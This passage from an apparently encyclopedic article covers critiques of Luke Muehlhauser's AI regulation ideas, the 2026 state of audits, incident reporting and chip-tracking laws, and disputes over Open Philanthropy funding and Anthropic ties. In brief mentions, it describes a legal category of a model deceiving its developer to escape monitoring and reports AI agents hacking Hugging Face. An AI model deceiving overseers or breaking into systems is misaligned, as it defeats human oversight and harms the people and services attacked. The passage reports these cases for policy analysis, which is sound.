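The economist Tyler Cowen reprinted the list with comments in *Ideas for regulating AI safety*, a post on Marginal Revolution. He accepted some of the ideas if regulators applied them liberally, noting that new iPhones need regulatory approval and have hardly been held back by it. He could not judge the licensing, security and testing rules without knowing how strict they would be and who would decide.

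Cowen criticized the chip security features most harshly, saying they sounded like "a complete surveillance society", at least for computers. He expected them to drive activity underground, and complained that nobody had modelled the fears behind them. He asked whether he could still bring a computer in from Mexico. He probably could, since Muehlhauser was writing about cutting-edge chips and suggested the October 2022 export threshold as a cutoff for tracking them. But ordinary computers keep getting faster, so a fixed threshold might eventually cover many more machines. Muehlhauser did not say who could access the monitoring data, which is a serious gap in a proposal that includes remote shutdown.

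Cowen also objected to making the supplier of a general-purpose technology liable for what people do with it. In his Bloomberg column *Who should be held liable for AI's harms?*, Cowen (2023) gave the example of robbers who plan a bank raid by email. Nobody would punish the email provider. The economic reasoning, excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *AI and economic liability* (2023), is that the provider has no control over the harm and is not the party that could prevent it most cheaply.

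The comparison works better for some harms than for others. If a thief steals a model because its developer neglected security, the developer may well have been best able to prevent the harm. An AI agent, unlike an email service, can also choose and carry out a series of actions. In *Moral and Legal Responsibility for General-Purpose Technologies*, Grimmelmann and Widder question the defence more broadly, asking why a technology's other uses should excuse its harmful ones. They list six factors that help show when the defence is convincing.

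Lawmakers have disagreed about liability too. The *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, a bill introduced in the Illinois General Assembly in February 2026, would shield frontier developers from liability for critical harms that they did not cause intentionally or recklessly, provided they published certain safety documents. Merely negligent developers could therefore escape liability, although Muehlhauser had specifically wanted liability law to cover negligent security.

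Finally, Cowen asked why Muehlhauser proposed so many regulations but did not mention the public money that already speeds up AI through the military, government research and universities. He jokingly suggested banning Canadian AI researchers as well. Muehlhauser had partly answered this in a footnote that discusses subsidies and immigration, which Cowen did not reprint. In it, Muehlhauser explained why he would not add new subsidies, but not why he left the existing ones alone.

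Muehlhauser does not seem to have replied. One reader copied Cowen's comments into the forum discussion, and another asked whether Open Philanthropy planned to share any of the reasoning behind the list, but neither got an answer there.

### Four of the ideas in late 2026

By December 2026, American lawmakers and companies had taken up parts of the list. There is no public evidence that Muehlhauser's post or his grantees caused this. Berger and Oehlsen had listed California's SB 53 and the bipartisan Preserving American Dominance in AI Act as valuable proposals of the same kind. They wrote that Open Philanthropy had funded some, but not all, of the policy work they described, and did not say whether it had funded work on either bill.

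Illinois became the first state to require **outside audits** when its governor signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The frontier AI laws in California and New York do not require such audits (Cooley, *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation*, 2026).

The state Senate's version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires annual audits, starting in 2028, of developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A developer and its auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. But *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, points out that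 the auditors mainly check whether a company is following its own published standards. Muehlhauser had wanted independent evaluation of the models themselves.

Six leading companies also signed a White House accord on 29 September 2026 under which an outside auditor or evaluator would assess whether their safety controls work, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The accord creates no new legal duties. The companies later agreed to hire the auditors by 31 December, but Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, noted that they had set no date for the auditors to finish. In 2023, a commenter on Muehlhauser's ideas had suggested that a handshake agreement among the few leading labs might achieve nearly as much as a law. The accord will test that idea, though any of the six companies could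 withdraw.

**Incident reporting.** Illinois will require developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026). The Senate's text exempts these reports from public records requests, much as Muehlhauser had suggested. But it leaves out many near misses. The theft of a model counts only if it leads to death or injury. A model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring can count before anyone is hurt, but only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and clearly raises the risk of catastrophe.

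Congress is considering a national version, the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026. It would require both incident reports and independent audits, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an article on the forum LessWrong, explains that three of the bill's four kinds of incident do not require any harm to have occurred. The bill would therefore cover more of the close calls that interested Muehlhauser. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page lists it as pending in a House committee.

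**Developer licences.** American law has moved towards registering developers rather than licensing them. Under the Senate's text, from January 2027 large developers may not develop or operate a frontier model in Illinois without filing a disclosure statement and paying a fee. The FRONTIER Act would create a public federal register of large developers. Registration lets the government know who is building these models, which was one of Muehlhauser's two reasons for proposing licences. It does much less for his other reason, which was to give the government more control over the models' spread.

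**Chip tracking.** The Chip Security Act would require a way to check whether exported AI chips have gone somewhere they should not. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists inspections, company statements and signals from the chips among the options. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the requirements "potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, said representatives of Nvidia, a member of the association, had told him privately that they could do it, though they never put this in writing.

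Rehman (2026), who has no legal training, argued in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that "periodic" inspections would give smugglers time to move chips before inspectors arrived. The text Rehman quotes covers only chips sent to or moved within foreign countries, so it would reveal little about who is assembling large clusters in the United States. Muehlhauser wanted the government to license those clusters too. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that on 3 December a Senate committee chairman agreed to attach three chip-export bills to the annual defence bill. The Chip Security Act is probably one of the three, but Congress had not yet passed the defence bill.

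## Funders' limits, the Anthropic board seat and political criticism

Critics of the AI grants that Muehlhauser's team recommends have asked who pays for them, whom the donors will not support, whether he had a conflict of interest and whether the grantees are independent. The evidence for each question is different, although people often combine them in public argument. For example, a donor can avoid conservative groups without owning shares in an AI company, and a grantee that depends on one funder can still criticise the companies that funder has invested in.

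### Who pays

The fortune of one couple, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, supplied most of the $7 billion that Coefficient Giving has given away so far, according to *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026). The organisation is on course to give $2 billion in 2026. These totals include global health and animal welfare, so they don't show who pays for AI governance.

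In November 2024 Muehlhauser posted a statement on the Effective Altruism Forum to correct what he considered misconceptions about the funding. He wrote that Open Philanthropy advised more than 20 other philanthropists interested in global catastrophic risks. Over the previous year it had helped move tens of millions of dollars from donors other than Good Ventures to groups working on those risks, including some that Good Ventures had recently stopped supporting. He hoped there would one day be several funders as large as Good Ventures.

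The critic who put Good Ventures' share at 95% or more was apparently Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind the forum LessWrong. He had a stake in the argument, since he has said that Lightcone lost its funding from Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. After Muehlhauser's denial, Habryka offered to bet on the figure.

The discussion under lukeprog's statement then turned to one large project in which other donors were putting up about $20 million a year. Habryka gave Open Philanthropy half the credit for that money, or $10 million. He set this against the roughly $600 million a year that Good Ventures gave on Open Philanthropy's advice:

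10 / (600 + 10) = 1.6%

By this calculation, Open Philanthropy would need about three such projects a year for the other donors' share to reach 5%. Crediting it with the full $20 million raises the share only to 3.2%.

But this calculation covers the whole organisation, and Muehlhauser was also talking about his own team. If Good Ventures paid for a hypothetical $50 million of AI governance grants in a year, the same $10 million from other donors would be about 17% of the total. Neither of them listed the grants behind their claims.

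### Whom Good Ventures would not support

Earlier in 2024, Good Ventures had decided to stop funding several smaller areas, which made up less than 5% of its annual giving, and to stop expanding into new causes for the time being. Open Philanthropy apologised to the affected grantees and acknowledged that depending so heavily on one funder was a structural risk, especially for work on global catastrophic risks.

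Habryka believed the limits also applied to AI policy. Piecing together things he had heard, he claimed that Open Philanthropy would not fund policy work that was "even slightly right of center", because Moskovitz was active in the Democratic Party. He thought this would polarise the field, since groups that wanted to work with Republicans might fear losing all their funding.

Muehlhauser, by contrast, wrote in his statement that almost all the work his organisation funded in the United States was nonpartisan or bipartisan and dealt with policymakers from both parties. He considered work with conservative audiences especially urgent because most people in AI governance were personally left of centre. His team regularly recommended right-of-centre proposals to "several funders".

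A reader called Jason asked whether this sentence's omission of Good Ventures was significant. Muehlhauser replied that Good Ventures had indicated some time ago that it was not the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre AI policy advocacy. He described the boundaries as "somewhat fuzzy", but far from Habryka's version of them. Someone asked which kinds of advocacy he meant, and he does not seem to have answered.

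He did not think the restriction should change what people did. His team had spent years looking for right-of-centre groups and had found only a few that seemed good enough. Other donors had millions of dollars, perhaps tens of millions, available for such work, so good proposals were scarcer than money. Good Ventures also paid for plenty of work that involved Republicans, and he gave the example of Horizon, which places fellows in government and policy jobs.

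Habryka was not persuaded. Muehlhauser had written that the other donors turned down most of Open Philanthropy's recommendations, so a founder who could not get money from Good Ventures had much worse odds. Habryka also thought that Muehlhauser's team did not know most of the people who could do good work on the right. Muehlhauser asked him to send them to the team's open call for proposals.

Muehlhauser and Habryka could be describing the same thing. If conservative founders expect a refusal, few will apply, and the funder will see a shortage of good proposals. To tell whether this explains the shortage, an outsider would need to know how many groups applied, why applications failed and how many founders gave up before applying. Muehlhauser gave no such figures, and Habryka named no founder who had been put off.

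In an exchange about the 2024 cuts, Moskovitz accepted Habryka's account that his decisions had had a chilling effect, said he had not intended it and offered to try to reduce it. That exchange was about Good Ventures' giving as a whole, so it only indirectly supports Habryka's claim about the right.

They also disagreed about the motive. In a podcast interview, *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me* (2025), Habryka argued that Good Ventures' worries about its reputation had come to restrict what Open Philanthropy could fund. He thought staff had too little contact with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions, so a project had to be *obviously* safe for the donor's reputation. The hosts called the episode one-sided and ended it by reading a written response from Open Philanthropy, which had declined to record its own episode. Moskovitz had already rejected the emphasis on reputation. He wrote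 that he felt responsible for what his money did and did not want to find that he had paid to give a platform to someone he loathed.

In October 2025 Open Philanthropy announced that Good Ventures would consider a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy grants, case by case. Open Philanthropy did not expect the change to make a huge difference, because it was already working with more donors. The announcement confirms that Good Ventures had previously limited such grants.

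### The seat on Anthropic's board

Neither Muehlhauser nor Anthropic seems to have published the date he joined the company's board. He was a member by April 2023, when he mentioned the position in his list of policy ideas, and he disclosed that year that he held no Anthropic shares and received no pay for the role. He left in 2024. Anthropic said he had decided to step down "to focus on his work at Open Philanthropy" and thanked him for help during its "first phase of growth", which suggests that he joined early.

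Online commentators reported that Muehlhauser had given a fuller explanation, which was that the seat conflicted with Open Philanthropy's policy work. One saw no conflict and worried about what it implied if an Anthropic director could not also advocate strong regulation. Another thought the board seat was the more important job, since Open Philanthropy could easily have replaced him with someone who held similar views. His seat was due to pass that July to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members own no shares in Anthropic and which appoints a growing part of the company's board.

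If the two roles did conflict in 2024, they had presumably done so for at least a year. Muehlhauser had no shares in Anthropic and drew no salary from it, which removed the most obvious personal motive, but a director normally owes duties to the company whether or not it pays him. During that year he publicly backed licences, outside testing and clearer liability for frontier developers, all of which would have imposed costs on Anthropic. This counts somewhat against the idea that he was protecting the company but doesn't rule it out, because large firms can sometimes bear such costs more easily than smaller competitors.

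In November 2024, about six months after he left, he wrote more bluntly that frontier AI companies were "creating enormous risks to humanity", that their safety and security precautions were inadequate and that they needed substantial regulation. He made no exception for Anthropic. He also said that Open Philanthropy's grantees criticised the companies too rarely, and that some organisations might prefer funders without its past or present connections to AI companies.

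Several of those connections did not involve Muehlhauser. Holden Karnofsky, the co-founder of Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. Mathews and Goldman (2025) reported in Fortune that he joined the company in January 2025 to help with its safety strategy. He had earlier disclosed that his wife had made a pledge, not legally binding, to give 80% of her Anthropic shares to charity. Her brother Dario Amodei, the chief executive, had once been a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy. Jason Matheny, whose work at CSET and RAND received large grants through Muehlhauser's programme, was one of the first five members of Anthropic's trust.

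### Good Ventures' Anthropic shares

Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. Another early investor has said that his policy, and roughly Moskovitz's, is to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety.

The size of the holding is much less certain. Bass (2026), a critic writing on X, alleged in September that Moskovitz had put Anthropic stock into Good Ventures' foundation, and that it grew there from $500 million in early 2025 to more than $7.7 billion about 16 months later. At the $60 billion valuation Mathews and Goldman gave for Anthropic in February 2025, a $500 million stake would have been a little under 1% of the company. A fifteenfold rise is large but possible for a company then preparing to go public.

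Bass called this an audit but cited no filing for the figures. Totals that ProPublica extracted from a tax return of Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation show $7.94 billion in assets and $7.76 billion after liabilities, but do not separate Anthropic from other investments. The second total is very close to Bass's figure for the Anthropic shares alone. That may be a coincidence, or Bass may have mistaken the foundation's net assets for its Anthropic stake.

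Even a much smaller holding would give a foundation a financial interest in AI regulation. The foundation would have more to give away when Anthropic does well, and it also pays groups that study, test and propose rules for AI companies. That interest doesn't clearly favor weak rules or strong ones, since regulation could hurt Anthropic or hurt its rivals more.

Donations from Anthropic's staff could strengthen the tie. Smith described Coefficient Giving as a favourite of Anthropic's executives and expected it to be one of two main channels for new AI fortunes. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, replied, "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation," and said he did not have the same personal stake in the rivalry between Anthropic and OpenAI. In *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, Stan (2026) was gloomier, concluding from the same interview that money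 for independent scrutiny of AI companies increasingly depends on those companies' value.

### Are the grantees independent?

The grantees have drawn political attention since at least 2023, when Politico covered congressional fellows supported by Open Philanthropy money. An outside funder that helps put staff in lawmakers' offices may gain influence there even if it never gives the staff instructions. It may also supply technical knowledge that the offices lack and cannot afford. Evidence about what the fellows worked on, and whether their advice differed from that of other staff, would be needed to choose between these explanations.

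The attacks became much louder in September 2026, as the heads of leading AI companies called for a slowdown and the Trump administration rejected one. Bass argued that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, could not judge Anthropic independently because its funders relied on Anthropic's shares. He made a similar charge against the Tarbell Center, which supports journalists who cover AI. He reasoned that both would lose their funding if Anthropic failed.

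The next day Fox News published *Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz's 'effective altruism' network tied to AI regulation push* (Mizell, 2026), which reported on what critics called a coordinated campaign of AI "doomerism". It also mentioned Coefficient Giving's plans to spend $1 billion on AI, a sum the organisation had made public in May. In the Washington Examiner, *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (Crozier, 2026) made the related claim that Anthropic's allies were backing organisations that warn about AI. In October *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (Wang, 2026) went further in the Stanford Review, alleging a "premeditated effort" involving political committees, charities, research groups and advocates.

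These writers criticized Moskovitz, Anthropic and effective altruism as a whole more than Muehlhauser. The shared funding they point to is real, and Coefficient Giving discloses much of it. But a common funder is weak evidence of a coordinated campaign, because people who already agree about a danger tend to take money from the same few donors. Stronger evidence would be a funder asking a grantee to change a finding, or a grantee softening one to keep a grant.

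Muehlhauser had answered an earlier form of the charge in 2024. He wrote that Open Philanthropy had funded hundreds of people who disagreed with it on fundamental points, including whether AI posed a catastrophic risk. He added that grantees often campaigned for different, sometimes nearly opposite, policies, and that some regularly proposed rules that nearly all frontier companies seemed to oppose. But one commentator on his departure from Anthropic's board had the impression that the few policy projects Open Philanthropy funded mostly worked on things Anthropic supported, such as the science of testing models, though neither the commentator nor Muehlhauser gave enough examples to settle the question.

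Muehlhauser later posted a colleague's list of staff and grantees who had criticised AI companies. He called it a convenience sample, so it shows that such criticism happens but not how often. When a reader asked about a journalist from Future Perfect, a section of the news site Vox, Muehlhauser replied that the list should not have included two Future Perfect writers, because Open Philanthropy had not funded the section.

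OpenAI brought in the nonprofit Redwood Research to help analyse a July 2026 incident in which AI agents hacked the developer site Hugging Face. Redwood had received $36 million from Coefficient Giving in November 2025, according to Smith. That funding made it far less dependent on OpenAI than a paid contractor would be, but its largest backers had invested in OpenAI's main rival. Berger argued that groups like Redwood would not exist without philanthropy and that regulators could later hire the experts these groups train. There is no sign that the investment affected Redwood's analysis.

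Trump officials attacked effective altruism as a movement rather than particular grants. In *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, Forlini (2026) collected examples for Fortune, including a Department of War post that called for "Americanism, not effective altruism". Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, called the ideology "dangerous". Forlini described the attacks as a way to discredit wider worries about AI before they turned into laws, and cited a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. The movement's politics made it an easy target, since 70% of respondents to a 2024 survey leaned left. This gives more weight to Muehlhauser's earlier concern about reaching conservatives, whatever the reason so few conservative groups had received money.

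By November, critics on the other side were complaining that the movement was too gentle with the industry. In *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, Williams (2026) argued that the movement had grown too close to AI companies and too willing to hand the future to AI. In *Taking AI Safety Seriously*, Hauser (2026) thought that advocates who truly feared a catastrophe would give up some of their other political preferences to prevent one. Some critics therefore believe that the money leads people to exaggerate the danger, while others believe that it weakens the response. Both groups infer what people think from who pays or employs them.

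### The shortage of grantmakers

In May 2026 a recruiting post for Coefficient Giving's AI teams, apparently written by Muehlhauser, said the organisation now had more money than its staff could assess grants for. It expected about $1 billion from Good Ventures in 2026 for AI grants, not only governance, plus more from dozens of other donors. The post said a new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year and might direct over $100 million. Without that person, it said, the money would usually go unspent for another year.

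A commenter called Scott, who had sometimes chosen grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), found this hard to believe. He named five groups that he thought could each use another $10 million, including METR, Tarbell and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception. SFF hired people for a month or two to give millions to groups that seemed good and short of money. Scott argued that if this worked, Coefficient Giving could do it too, and that if it was too hard to do well, SFF was probably doing harm and should stop.

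Muehlhauser answered that a good organisation could still have a funding gap for several reasons. It might want to rely less on Coefficient Giving, or the extra work might be useful but fall below the funding bar. It might have found new uses for money soon after its last grant, before anyone had time to reassess it, or it might be waiting in the queue. He added that he doubted some of SFF's grantees because of things he knew about them, and wondered whether grantmakers with more time would have made the same choices. Another reader pointed out that Coefficient Giving had already funded almost all of Scott's five examples, most of them within the past year.

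Only some of these reasons support the case for hiring. More staff could clear the queue and check on past grantees more often, but they could not make a weak project worth funding or give a group like METR a more varied set of donors. Muehlhauser did not say how much of the money was delayed for each reason. His team had also closed a request for proposals so that staff could spend more time designing projects and finding founders for them. In 2024 he had told Habryka to send promising right-of-centre founders to an open call of this kind. With fewer open calls, funding depends more on whom the grantmakers already know.
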